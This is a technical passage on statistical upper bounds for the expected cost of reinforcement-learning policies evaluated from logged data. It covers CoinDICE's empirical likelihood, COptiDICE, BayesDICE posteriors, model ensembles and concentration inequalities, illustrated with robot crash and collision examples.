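One can therefore start from the worst case by setting $\hat Q=1$, the maximum cost, for every action. In the short-cut example, a crash-free short cut then scores $1+50\times(0-1)=-49$, and every other run scores 1. This is the same as weighting the maximum cost minus the observed cost. The nominal 95% bound now fails in about 3% of datasets instead of 61%.

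The bound is also much looser. A dataset with ten short cuts and no crashes gives an upper bound of about 0.52, while a direct binomial calculation from those ten short cuts gives 0.26. The policy fails a budget of 0.01 under either bound, which is the right decision after only ten trials. If the logs contain no short cuts, the pessimistic estimate stays at 1, whereas the estimate with $\hat Q=0$ is zero.

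## How does empirical likelihood give a cost bound from correction ratios?

Empirical likelihood finds an upper bound by slightly changing the weights of the logged records and taking the highest policy cost that any allowed set of weights implies. *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to sequences of decisions by re-estimating the correction ratios for each set of weights. The method doesn't need the behaviour policy's action probabilities. In large samples, its bound is close to the one from a normal approximation, and both bounds can be zero when the logs contain no costly events.

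### The flow equation

A correction ratio compares the target policy's visits with the dataset's, but nobody has run the target policy. The flow equation makes it possible to work out those visits from recorded transitions. Let $d(s,a)$ be the share of discounted time that the target policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\mu_0$ be the distribution of starting states. Every visit either begins a run or follows an earlier visit, so

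$$d(s',a')=\pi(a'\mid s')\Big[(1-\gamma)\,\mu_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}T(s'\mid s,a)\,d(s,a)\Big].$$

For example, suppose a robot starts outside the loading bay. At each step, it enters with probability 3.25% if it is outside and leaves with probability 50% if it is inside. At $\gamma=0.99$, its share of time in the bay satisfies $d=0.99\,[0.0325(1-d)+0.5d]$, which gives $d=6\%$. If the bay accounts for 2% of the logs, its correction ratio is 3.

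In larger problems, one writes $d$ as the correction ratio $w$ times the dataset's own share. Multiplying both sides by any test function $f$ and summing then gives

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E[f(s_0,a_0)]+\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[w(s,a)\big(\gamma f(s',a')-f(s,a)\big)\big]=0,$$

where $a_0$ and $a'$ are actions drawn from the target policy. Both expectations are averages over available data, and the behaviour policy's probabilities appear in neither. The true ratios satisfy this equation for every $f$. Shi and colleagues therefore estimate $w$ by solving a minimax problem: for each candidate $w$, find the test function that violates the equation most, then choose the $w$ for which this worst violation is smallest.

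Dai and colleagues use a different minimax problem, which gives the policy cost directly:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\tilde J=\max_{w\ge0}\,\min_{Q}\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E[Q(s_0,a_0)]+\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[w(s,a)\big(c+\gamma Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big)\big].$$

The expression on the right is the doubly robust estimate with correction ratios, multiplied by $1-\gamma$. $Q$ is a weighted sum of chosen features. The inner minimum is minus infinity unless $w$ satisfies the flow equation for all those features, so the solution is the highest cost among the ratios that satisfy it.

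If the features are too few, more ratios satisfy the equation and the estimate is too high. With only a constant feature, the equation requires only that the ratios average 1, and the estimate is the highest cost of any state and action in the data. Dai and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the estimated cost per step is never too low and exceeds the truth by at most twice the largest error of the best available $Q$. This guarantee is weak for long horizons. At $\gamma=0.99$, where $Q$ can reach 100, an error of 0.5 in $Q$ allows the estimate to be too high by 1 per step, which is the largest possible cost.

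For an upper bound on cost, the error is at least in the safe direction. If an analyst enters costs as negative rewards, the direction reverses, because the maximum then selects the ratios with the lowest cost. The error is also only sure to be in the safe direction if the class of candidate ratios contains the true one, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

*Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) shows that estimated ratios that violate the flow equation can give inaccurate value estimates. A popular training shortcut that omits part of the gradient produces ratios that compare the two policies' action probabilities within each state but ignore how often each policy reaches the state. If both policies act alike inside the loading bay, such a ratio is 1 there, even though the new policy spends three times as long in the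 bay. In tests on three simulated robots, value estimates from these ratios had root-mean-square errors of 91, 88 and 112. A second step that restored the flow equation reduced the errors to 21, 26 and 9.

### Reweighting a plain average

Empirical likelihood is easiest to follow when the target policy itself has produced $n$ independent costs $c_1,\dots,c_n$. The ordinary average gives each one a weight of $1/n$. An upper bound comes from choosing other weights $p_i$, which are never negative and sum to 1, to solve

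$$U=\max_{p}\sum_i p_i c_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_i(np_i-1)^2\le\frac{\xi}{n}.$$

The left side of the constraint is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the weights are from equal. If $\bar c$ is the average cost and $s$ its standard deviation across records, the solution is

$$U=\bar c+\sqrt{\xi}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

provided that it makes no weight negative. With $\xi=2.71$, the square of 1.645, this is exactly the normal 95% upper bound.

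The original form of empirical likelihood measures distance differently and requires $-2\sum_i\log(np_i)\le\xi$. CoinDICE's algorithm uses a third measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\sum_i p_i\log(np_i)$, with a limit of $\xi/(2n)$. For a robot that has caused a collision in 7% of its shifts, the bounds on its collision rate are:

| 95% upper bound | 7 collisions in 100 shifts | 700 collisions in 10,000 shifts |
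|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.112 | 0.0742 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.112 | 0.0742 |
| KL divergence | 0.116 | 0.0742 |
| Original empirical likelihood | 0.120 | 0.0743 |
| Exact binomial | 0.127 | 0.0743 |

In the smaller sample, the chi-squared version multiplies the weight of each collision by 1.60, and the original version by 1.71. The original version therefore allows for more of the skewness in rare costs. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of methods that optimise against the worst case in a set of distributions, notes that empirical likelihood typically gives asymmetric intervals, unlike the normal approximation. With rare costs, the interval extends further above the estimate than below it.

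This can greatly affect a safety decision. In the short-cut example with 3,000 runs and $\hat Q=0$, the normal bound is only 0.044 for a dataset with one crash. That is below the true cost of 0.05, and the normal bound fails in about 20% of datasets. With one crash, original empirical likelihood gives a bound of 0.061, so its bound fails only in the 5% of datasets that contain no crash.

In datasets with no recorded events, every version gives a bound of zero, because reweighting only changes how much recorded events count. With 500 runs, the normal bound fails only in such datasets, so empirical likelihood fails just as often.

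One could add an artificial record with the highest possible cost and an initial weight of zero, then let the original version move some weight to it. After 100 runs of the target policy without a failure, this gives an upper bound of 0.013 on the failure rate, which is still too low, since the exact bound is 0.030.

*Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) supplies much of the theory behind CoinDICE and proves that the coverage of such intervals converges to the nominal level as the number of records grows. The analyst doesn't have to estimate a variance, because the search over weights already reflects how much the records vary.

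Empirical likelihood has given encouraging results for one-step decisions, where a policy chooses one action in each situation. *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits* (2019) tested it on 40 datasets, with 60 evaluations of each. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 97.5% of the 2,400 evaluations. Binomial intervals contained it in 99.6%, but were typically 2.89 times as wide. For normal intervals, the uncertainty range for coverage was 90.0% to 92.3%, clearly below 95%. These intervals are two-sided, so the results don't show which method failed more often on the upper side.

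### From an average to a policy cost

In a sequence of decisions, changing the records' weights also changes the transition probabilities that the data imply, and hence the correction ratios. CoinDICE solves for both together. Its upper bound on cost per step is

$$(1-\gamma)\,U=\max_{p}\max_{w\ge0}\sum_i p_i\,w(s_i,a_i)\,c_i,$$

where $p$ must stay within the allowed divergence from equal weights and $w$ must satisfy the flow equation in the *reweighted* data.

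With a separate feature for each state and action, this amounts to finding the highest-cost model close to the one estimated from transition counts. Suppose 2 of the corridor robot's 100 recorded corridor steps end in a jam that costs 1 per step forever. At $\gamma=0.99$, the estimated policy cost is 66. The KL version can raise the jam probability from 2% to 4.7%, which gives an upper bound of 82. Applying the exact binomial limit of 6.2% to the jam probability gives 86. A normal approximation for the policy cost gives 92, because it ignores that the cost levels off as it approaches its maximum of 100.

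The bootstrap also reweights the data, but it does so at random and needs many repetitions. A record drawn twice counts double, and an omitted one counts zero. A typical resample has a chi-squared divergence of about 1 from the original data, whereas the limit for a one-sided 95% bound is $2.71/n$, or 0.0027 with 1,000 records. Resamples can be this much further away because most of their weight changes are unrelated to the policy's cost, while CoinDICE moves the weights only in the direction that raises the cost.

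To solve the problem, Dai and colleagues give each record a score,

$$\ell_i=(1-\gamma)\,Q(s_{0,i},a_{0,i})+w(s_i,a_i)\big(c_i+\gamma Q(s_i',a_i')-Q(s_i,a_i)\big).$$

For the KL divergence, the worst weights are proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is just large enough to keep them within the limit. The algorithm improves $w$ and $Q$ under the current weights, then recalculates the weights, and repeats. An interval needs two such optimisations, one for each end, but a cost bound needs only the one for the upper end. A bootstrap with 2,000 resamples would need 2,000 fits.

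The limit $\xi$ comes from the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. It is the 95th percentile, 3.84, for a two-sided 95% interval and the 90th percentile, 2.71, for a one-sided 95% upper bound. There is only one degree of freedom because the policy cost is a single number, even if the flow equation involves many features. Dai and colleagues point out that applying earlier results directly would give one degree of freedom for each equation, and so 100 for 100 features. The 95% interval would then use $\xi=124$ and be nearly six times as wide.

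### What the proof assumes

Dai and colleagues prove that coverage approaches the nominal level under several conditions. The correction ratios must be bounded, which requires the data to support the target policy. The minimax problem must have a unique solution, and the features must be able to represent the true $Q$. If they can't, the interval does not account for the resulting error.

Dai and colleagues also suggest learning the features with a neural network, but acknowledge that the conditions for the coverage result then no longer hold.

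The proof assumes that transitions are independent, although Dai and colleagues expect the result to extend to long trajectories in which the influence of early events fades quickly. Shi and colleagues blame the independence assumption for CoinDICE's low coverage in their CartPole and Diabetes tests. Bias may also be a cause, because CoinDICE uses the same kind of score as the doubly robust interval, and bias probably lowered that interval's coverage in the same tests. If both $w$ and $Q$ are wrong, slightly reweighting the data may not reveal the error.

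Dai and colleagues derive a version for finite samples too, but it was too conservative to use in their experiments. Its proof relies on a union bound, which adds up the chances of failure over all the combinations of $w$ and $Q$ that the algorithm might select. The required $\xi$ is at least

$$18\Big[\log\frac{12}{\alpha}+2\,(d_w+d_Q-1)\log n\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the allowed failure rate and $d_w$ and $d_Q$ are the VC dimensions of the two function classes, a standard measure of their flexibility. With $d_w=d_Q=10$, 10,000 transitions and $\alpha=0.05$, $\xi$ is about 6,400 instead of 3.84, which multiplies the margin by roughly 40. The theorem then adds a further correction of at least $11M\xi/(6n)$, where $M$ is a limit on the size of any record's score. In this example the correction is about $1.2M$, more than the largest possible cost per step, so the bound is vacuous.

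### Tests of CoinDICE

Dai and colleagues used the asymptotic version in all their experiments and measured coverage over 200 random datasets in each setting. They compared it with three intervals based on importance weighting: a guaranteed interval from Bernstein's inequality, a Student's *t* interval, and a BCa bootstrap interval.

The simplest test was a bandit with two actions. The target policy chose the better action 95% of the time and the behaviour policy 55%. CoinDICE's coverage was close to nominal and its intervals were especially narrow. Student's *t* and the bootstrap also had coverage close to nominal, but did worse with little data.

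The next two tests were FrozenLake, with 100-step trajectories, and Taxi, with 2,000 states and 500-step trajectories. Both restarted at random whenever an episode ended, so runs could continue indefinitely. In FrozenLake, noise in the behaviour policy reduced the average reward from 0.74 to 0.24. CoinDICE again had more accurate coverage and narrower intervals than the alternatives, whose coverage was much worse than in the bandit test.

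These results support using correction ratios for long runs. They are weaker evidence for empirical likelihood, because importance weighting is a weak baseline over hundreds of steps. A comparison with a normal or bootstrap interval around an estimate that uses correction ratios would have been more informative. All the coverage figures are for two-sided intervals.

The last test used Reacher, a simulated robot arm, with 25 trajectories of 100 steps and a neural network with one hidden layer. To allow for the networks' approximation error, Dai and colleagues compared CoinDICE's intervals with the median prediction of a large ensemble of networks trained on the off-policy data, instead of the target policy's true value. They compared the importance-weighted intervals with the median of many importance-weighted estimates.

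This test checks whether an interval is wide enough for the variation around a method's typical estimate, but it can't detect an error in that estimate that the whole ensemble shares. For example, if all the networks understated a policy's cost by three standard errors, a correctly sized 95% interval would still cover the ensemble's median 95% of the time, but its upper end would be above the true cost only about 15% of the time. Each method also had its own reference value, so the comparison doesn't show which intervals were closer to the truth.

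Even by this easier standard, CoinDICE's coverage fell short on Reacher. Dai and colleagues think the optimisation probably caused this. An incomplete search for the worst weights is a particular concern for safety because it leaves the upper bound on cost too low.

### Constraining an upper bound during training

Lee and colleagues use a related bound to train a policy. Their method, COptiDICE, learns the correction ratios of the policy that maximizes reward while keeping an upper bound on its cost within budget. If the bound exceeds the budget, the algorithm increases the weight on cost.

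Solving CoinDICE's full problem at every training step would be slow. COptiDICE already has a current set of ratios, so it holds them fixed and searches only over the records' weights:

$$(1-\gamma)\,U=\min_{\tau\ge0,\;\chi}\;\tau\log\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\big]+\tau\epsilon.$$

The score $\ell$ has the same form as in CoinDICE, with a learned function $\chi(s)$ in place of $Q$. The number $\tau$ corresponds to $\lambda$, and $\epsilon$ is the largest KL divergence allowed. Setting $\epsilon=0$ gives the plain cost estimate. CoinDICE's coverage theorem does not apply when the ratios stay fixed.

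Lee and colleagues treat $\epsilon$ as a setting to tune. In their small random problems they used $0.1/N$, where $N$ is the number of trajectories. The confidence level this implies depends on how much information a trajectory contains. If each trajectory counts as one independent record, the margin is 0.45 standard errors, which gives a one-sided confidence level of about 67%. If all the steps in a trajectory are independent, the margin could be as large as 3.2 standard errors, since a trajectory has at most 50 steps.

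Lee and colleagues quote a formula for calibrating $\epsilon$ that uses the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution for a 95% upper bound and doesn't halve it for the KL divergence. This gives a margin of 2.77 standard errors instead of 1.645, so the bound is safe but looser than necessary.

The neural-network version estimates the average inside the logarithm from batches of 1,024 records, which biases the cost bound downward, the unsafe direction. Because the logarithm is concave, the value for a batch is on average lower than the value for the full dataset. For example, if one record in 10,000 has a very high score, about 90% of batches omit it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the bias but do not give its direction.

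In the random problems described earlier, constraining the upper bound still worked better than constraining the plain estimate for budgets from 0.08 to 0.12, for data from a mixture of safe and unsafe policies, and for behaviour policies that used only two or three of the four actions. With very little data, constraining the upper bound reduced the reward.

Lee and colleagues also tested four simulated control tasks in which a step costs 1 if it violates a safety limit. The budget was violations on 10% of steps for a cart with a pole and a two-legged walker, and on 30% for a four-legged robot and a humanoid. In the main datasets, 80% of the trajectories met the constraint. The plain version still often exceeded the budget, and the version with an upper bound did so less often. Each result is an average over five runs, so these tests can't establish how often the bound was correct.

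Kim and colleagues later ran COptiDICE on 38 tasks from DSRL, a benchmark for learning safe policies from fixed data. They rescaled costs so that the budget was 1, and compared it with their own method, CORSDICE:

| Group of tasks | Number of tasks | COptiDICE: average cost | COptiDICE: tasks over budget | CORSDICE: average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium | 21 | 1.78 | 12 | 0.71 |
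| Bullet Safety Gym | 8 | 1.47 | 6 | 0.77 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 1.58 | 7 | 0.85 |

CORSDICE's average cost was within budget on every task, although it constrains a cost estimate with no margin. It restores the flow equation before estimating cost, and Kim and colleagues credit its success partly to the more accurate estimates. They describe COptiDICE without its upper bound, so the comparison may have used the version without it. Either way, a policy can stay within budget without a margin if the cost estimate is good enough, and a small margin may not compensate for bad correction ratios.

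### Later work

Recent work on empirical likelihood has focused on one-step decisions. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) uses the 2019 bandit method as a baseline. *Bayesian Inference of Contextual Bandit Policies via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) combines empirical likelihood with a prior to get a posterior distribution for a policy's value. This combination needs its own justification because empirical likelihood is not an ordinary likelihood. The survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still gives CoinDICE as its example of using empirical likelihood for off-policy intervals.

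## What does a Bayesian posterior say about a policy's cost?

When the logs contain no costly events, a normal approximation, the bootstrap and empirical likelihood can all give an upper bound of zero. A Bayesian analysis can avoid this because it starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the policy's cost that represents the analyst's beliefs before seeing the data. Updating the prior with the data gives the posterior, and the value with 95% of the posterior's probability below it is a 95% credible upper bound. This bound expresses a belief about the cost, and over repeated datasets it may fall below the true cost more than 5% of the time.

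### The same data under two priors

Suppose a robot completes 100 runs of the target policy without a crash. A crash costs 1 and nothing else has a cost, so the policy's cost is the probability of a crash. If the prior for this probability is a beta distribution, Beta$(a,b)$, the posterior after $k$ crashes in $n$ runs is Beta$(a+k,\,b+n-k)$.

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all crash probabilities as equally likely. A more optimistic analyst might choose Beta(1, 99), which has a mean of 1% and has the same effect as adding 98 crash-free runs to the data. For $a=1$ and no crashes, the 95% credible bound is

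$$U=1-0.05^{1/(b+n)}.$$

This is 0.029 under the uniform prior and 0.015 under the optimistic one. With a budget of 0.02, only the optimistic analyst would deploy the policy.

The next table shows how often each bound would fall below the true cost over repeated datasets of 100 runs:

| True crash probability | Failure rate, uniform prior | Failure rate, optimistic prior |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 13% |
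| 3% | 5% | 19% |
| 5% | 4% | 44% |

The uniform prior happens to give nearly the exact binomial bound, so its failure rate stays close to 5% or below. The optimistic bound fails far too often if the policy is dangerous, but the optimistic prior gives a crash probability above 5% only a 0.6% chance. If we drew the crash probability from this prior and then generated the data, the bound would fail exactly 5% of the time. *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2024) draws the same distinction: a Bayesian interval treats the unknown parameter as random and includes this randomness in its stated probability.

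If the prior matches the population of policies that a firm tests, then on average at most 5% of the policies that pass under a 95% credible bound are over budget. A bound with 95% coverage doesn't guarantee this, and in the earlier example nearly half of the policies that passed were over budget. With a prior that reflects how many candidates are dangerous, a policy needs stronger evidence to pass.

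Where there is no data, the credible bound comes entirely from the prior. If the logs contain no runs of a short cut, the 95% bound on its crash probability is 0.95 under the uniform prior and 0.030 under the optimistic one. More logs without short cuts will not change either bound.

### When credible bounds have the right coverage

With enough data, the influence of the prior fades. Under the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior for a smooth model with a fixed number of parameters approaches a normal distribution whose variance matches the sampling variance of an efficient estimate (Bochkina, 2022, *Bernstein – von Mises theorem and misspecified models*). A 95% credible bound then has about 95% coverage if the model is correct and the prior gives some weight to values near the truth.

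How much data is enough depends on the prior. If the true crash probability is 5%, the optimistic bound fails in 44% of datasets with 100 runs and still fails in about 7% of datasets with 10,000 runs.

If the model is wrong, more data may not correct the posterior's width. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that the posterior still becomes approximately normal, but generally with the wrong width. Their example assumes that observations have a variance of 1 when the true variance is $\sigma^2$. The posterior's standard deviation is $1/\sqrt n$, while the estimate's true standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt n$, which is $\sigma$ times as large at every sample size.

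With $\sigma=10$, a two-sided 95% credible interval contains the true mean only 16% of the time, but a one-sided 95% upper bound is above it 57% of the time. The upper bound's coverage stays above 50% however large $\sigma$ is, because the posterior is still centred on an unbiased estimate. Treating the steps as independent in the earlier overheated-motor example would cause an error of this size.

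The posterior can also have the wrong centre. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that it concentrates on the member of the model class closest to the true distribution in KL divergence. If that member underestimates the policy's cost, as the straight line fitted to collision costs does, the upper bound's coverage falls towards zero.

### BayesDICE and its missing likelihood

For sequences of decisions, *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) introduces BayesDICE, which produces a distribution over correction ratios and hence over the policy's cost. Bayes' rule requires a likelihood, the probability of the data for each possible set of ratios. Correction ratios do not determine how likely the recorded transitions were, so BayesDICE instead scores each set of ratios by how badly it violates the flow equation.

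Let $\phi(s,a)$ be a vector of features and $w(s,a)$ a candidate set of ratios. The violation is

$$\ell(w)=\Big\lVert(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E[\phi(s_0,a_0)]+\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[w(s,a)\big(\gamma\phi(s',a')-\phi(s,a)\big)\big]\Big\rVert^2 .$$

Even the true ratios violate the equation slightly in a finite dataset, so BayesDICE allows a tolerance $\epsilon$. It looks for a distribution $q$ that stays close to a prior $p_0$ but puts most of its probability on ratios within the tolerance:

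$$\min_q\;\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p_0)-\lambda\,P_q\big(\ell(w)\le\epsilon\big).$$

The probability in this objective is hard to optimise. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the violation exceeds $\epsilon$ is at most its average divided by $\epsilon$. Yang and colleagues use this to replace the objective with

$$\min_q\;\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p_0)+\frac{\lambda}{\epsilon}\,\mathbb E_q[\ell(w)].$$

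Without restrictions on the form of $q$, the solution is

$$q(w)\propto p_0(w)\,e^{-(\lambda/\epsilon)\,\ell(w)} .$$

An ordinary posterior has the likelihood where this distribution has the exponential. Bochkina calls a distribution that uses a loss in place of the negative log-likelihood a Gibbs posterior. One can treat the exponential as a likelihood, but Yang and colleagues call that likelihood improper in the 2022 version of their paper.

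BayesDICE gets a distribution for the cost per step by repeatedly drawing ratios from $q$ and using them as weights to average the recorded costs. The prior is therefore on the ratios, not the costs. If every recorded cost is zero, every draw also gives a cost of zero, so BayesDICE lacks the main advantage of the beta calculation.

### The tuning parameter sets the width

An ordinary likelihood sharpens as data accumulate, because each record contributes a factor. But the violation $\ell$ is computed from averages, so the posterior's width depends on the user's choice of $\lambda/\epsilon$.

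Take the earlier warehouse robot, which enters the loading bay with probability 3.25% per step and leaves with probability 50%. Let each step in the bay cost 1, so the cost per step is the share of discounted time $d$ that the robot spends there. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a single feature that marks the bay, the violation is

$$\ell=\big(0.99\,[0.0325(1-d)+0.5d]-d\big)^2\approx0.29\,(0.060-d)^2 .$$

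With a flat prior, the posterior for $d$ is approximately normal, with mean 0.060 and a standard deviation proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda/\epsilon}$. With 10,000 records, 200 of them from the bay, the estimate of $d$ has a standard error of 0.0050 because the estimated chances of entering and leaving vary between datasets.

| $\lambda/\epsilon$ | Posterior standard deviation | 95% credible bound | Coverage |
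|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 0.016 | 0.086 | nearly 100% |
| 70,000 | 0.0050 | 0.068 | 95% |
| 700,000 | 0.0016 | 0.062 | 70% |

All three rows use the same data. The middle value is correct only because it matches the standard error, which comes from a separate calculation. With four times as much data, the standard error would halve and the correct $\lambda/\epsilon$ would be 280,000. If the user left $\lambda/\epsilon$ at 70,000, the posterior would not narrow.

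The 2022 version includes a theorem that helps to choose $\epsilon$. With $n$ independent transitions, the true ratios are within the tolerance with probability at least $1-\exp(-n\epsilon^2/2C)$, where $C$ depends on limits on the ratios and features. For a fixed probability, $\epsilon$ can shrink as $1/\sqrt n$. If $\lambda$ stays fixed, the posterior's standard deviation then shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$, so credible bounds on large datasets become too wide, which is safer than too narrow. The theorem gives no rule for choosing $\lambda$.

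BayesDICE's output is thus a posterior in the sense that it updates a prior using a measure of fit to the data. Its construction does not guarantee that a 95% credible bound will be correct in 95% of datasets, or even that it is the right belief for someone who holds the prior, so the bound's coverage has to be measured.

### Interval and ranking experiments

Yang and colleagues compared BayesDICE with alternatives that included the three importance-weighted intervals from the CoinDICE tests. They measured coverage over 200 random datasets in each setting, at nominal levels from 60% to 95%. The tests used 50 to 200 samples of a two-armed bandit, 50 or 100 trajectories of FrozenLake, 20 or 50 of Taxi, and 25 of the Reacher robot arm. BayesDICE's coverage closely followed the nominal level in all four tasks, and its intervals were narrow.

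These baselines are weak over long runs, so Yang and colleagues also ran tests in FrozenLake and Taxi with the same three intervals built around estimates that use correction ratios. BayesDICE and CoinDICE still did much better, which suggests that their advantage does not come only from avoiding long products of weights.

BayesDICE's intervals also changed little when the mean of its prior ranged from 0.1 to 10 and the variance from 0.1 to 1. The standard version uses a normal prior with variance 1 for each ratio. The flow constraint evidently dominated the prior in these tests, which makes the choice of $\lambda/\epsilon$ more important. The good coverage suggests that the chosen value suited these tasks, but an analyst with a single dataset from a new task can't check whether it suits theirs. The coverage figures are again for two-sided intervals.

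Yang and colleagues designed BayesDICE mainly to choose among policies. Their procedure draws a possible value for each policy from its posterior, scores every ranking against the drawn values, and repeats this many times to find the ranking with the best average score. The score can be regret, which is how much worse the best selected policy is than the best one available, or the share of the truly best policies that the ranking places at the top.

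They tested this with five policies each in the bandit and Reacher tasks. Optimising the same score later used for evaluation generally worked best. Ranking by a lower bound on reward, the usual cautious choice, did not always give the least regret. The 2020 version reports that the lower bound almost always did worse than the mean or the upper bound.

Suppose policy A has a posterior mean cost of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and policy B has a mean of 0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.005. If both posteriors are normal, the 95% upper bounds are 0.099 for A and 0.078 for B, so ranking by upper bound selects B. But the expected regret of choosing B is about 0.025, compared with 0.005 for A, because A probably has the lower cost.

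The upper bound is still the right criterion for a safety budget. If the budget is 0.08, A has a 16% chance of exceeding it, compared with 2% for B. Choosing a policy for low regret, so that it is close to the best, can mean taking a risk that is too high for a safety budget.

BayesDICE also treats the policies' posteriors as independent, although they come from the same data. If two policies both use the loading bay and the data happen to understate costs there, both cost estimates will be too low. BayesDICE may then misjudge how likely one policy is to be better than the other. The independence assumption does not affect the credible bound for a single policy.

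### Posteriors over dynamics models

Another Bayesian approach puts the distribution on the transition probabilities. Each draw from the posterior is a complete environment, and the target policy's costs across many draws form a posterior for its cost. Yang and colleagues avoid this approach because errors in learned models typically compound over long runs.

In small problems, the Bayesian approach has a proper likelihood and no tuning parameter like $\lambda/\epsilon$. Suppose 2 of the corridor robot's 100 recorded steps end in a permanent jam. With a uniform prior, the posterior for the jam probability is Beta(3, 99), and its 95th percentile is 6.1%. At $\gamma=0.99$, this gives a credible bound of 86 on the policy cost, the same as the exact binomial bound. The optimistic prior lowers the bound to 76.

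Methods that use neural networks usually replace the posterior with an ensemble. Two methods from 2026 treat the transition model as a random variable and reweight an ensemble of ten networks, but neither method's weights measure how well a network fits the recorded transitions.

*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* gives each model a weight proportional to $e^{-\beta F}$, the same form as in BayesDICE. $F$ is the average squared difference between the current value function $Q$ and a one-step lookahead from that model. The lookahead uses the model's own next states instead of the recorded ones, so a model gets more weight when its lookahead is closer to $Q$, even if the model and $Q$ are both wrong.

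As in BayesDICE, the tuning parameter controls the spread. On HalfCheetah, the ten weighted models were equivalent to 1.3 to 2.0 equally weighted ones with $\beta=1$, and they were equivalent to 1.1 or 1.2 with $\beta=5$. A credible bound from so few models would reflect little more than one network's prediction. The predicted returns were also consistently higher than the real ones. The paper presents this as evidence that the method avoids excessive pessimism, but the same optimism about cost would make the estimate too low, which is unsafe.

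Lin and colleagues average only the most pessimistic models and weight each one by $e^{-q/\lambda}$, where $q$ is its prediction of future reward. With their setting of $\lambda=0.33$, a model that predicts one unit less reward gets about 21 times the weight, so changing the unit of reward would change the posterior. If the method were applied to costs, the models that predict the highest costs would get the most weight. In their HalfCheetah learning curves, the predicted return stayed below the true return, as intended.

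Both papers report policy scores averaged over four random seeds. Neither measures interval coverage, which would require retraining the ensemble on hundreds of new datasets.

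## Which bounds hold with a finite sample, and how loose are they?

Normal, bootstrap and empirical-likelihood bounds reach their nominal coverage only as the sample grows, unless one adds so much noise to the costs that the bound becomes vacuous. Other methods guarantee at least 95% coverage at any sample size if their assumptions hold, but their bounds are wider, and some of these methods bound something other than the policy's expected cost.

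### Concentration bounds on weighted returns

A concentration inequality limits how far an average of independent values is likely to stray from its expected value, whatever the sample size. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) applies such inequalities to importance-weighted returns. The wide range of the weights makes this difficult. In the paper's version of Mountain Car, runs last 20 steps and returns lie between 0 and 1, but a weighted return could in principle exceed a billion. The largest weighted return in 100,000 runs was about 316, and the average was 0.191.

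Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin is proportional to the largest possible weighted return, gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000 on the expected return. An empirical Bernstein inequality, which also uses the sample variance, gave −129,703. Thomas and colleagues instead cap each weighted return at a threshold $c$, which raised the bound to 0.154. Capping reduces the range to $c$ and can only lower the expected value, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. The cap must not depend on the values it is applied to, so they choose it with one twentieth of the data and compute the bound from the rest.

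For a cost, capping is unsafe, because an upper bound on a reduced average may lie below the true cost. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*, fix this by subtracting the largest possible value before weighting and adding it back afterwards. For costs $C_i$ between 0 and 1 and weights $\rho_i$, this amounts to weighting the cost that each run *avoided*, $X_i=\rho_i(1-C_i)$, and capping it to get $Y_i=\min(X_i,c)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy cost is then at most

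$$U=1-\bar Y+s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $\bar Y$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the $n$ capped values.

The trajectories must be independent, and the analyst must know how likely the behaviour policy was to take each recorded action. Chandak and colleagues warn that their methods are unsuitable for hard guarantees if the analyst has to estimate these probabilities.

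### How much wider than a normal bound?

At $\delta=0.05$, the first margin in the formula is 2.72 standard errors, compared with 1.645 for a normal bound. The second depends on the cap and shrinks faster. Take the warehouse short cut again, which the new policy always uses and which ends in a crash 5% of the time. Each recorded short cut has a weight of 50, so the natural cap is 50. The typical margins above the estimated cost are:

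| 95% upper bound | 500 runs | 10,000 runs | 1,000,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| Thomas and colleagues, for costs | 1.69 | 0.23 | 0.019 |
| Cantelli | 1.38 | 0.31 | 0.031 |
| Hoeffding | 2.74 | 0.61 | 0.061 |

With 500 runs, every guaranteed bound exceeds the largest possible cost. If the true cost is 0.05, lowering the bound to 0.10 takes about 50,000 runs with the normal approximation and 154,000 with the guarantee. Using three times as many runs seems reasonable here, given how badly the normal bound can fail.

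The Cantelli row uses a bound from *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018). The bound has no range term and requires only the average squared weight, so it holds even if the weights have no upper limit, as often happens with continuous actions. Its margin is $4.36\sqrt{m/n}$, where $m$ is the average squared weight. In this example $m$ is exactly 50, but in a longer problem it depends on the unknown environment, and using an estimate of it weakens the guarantee.

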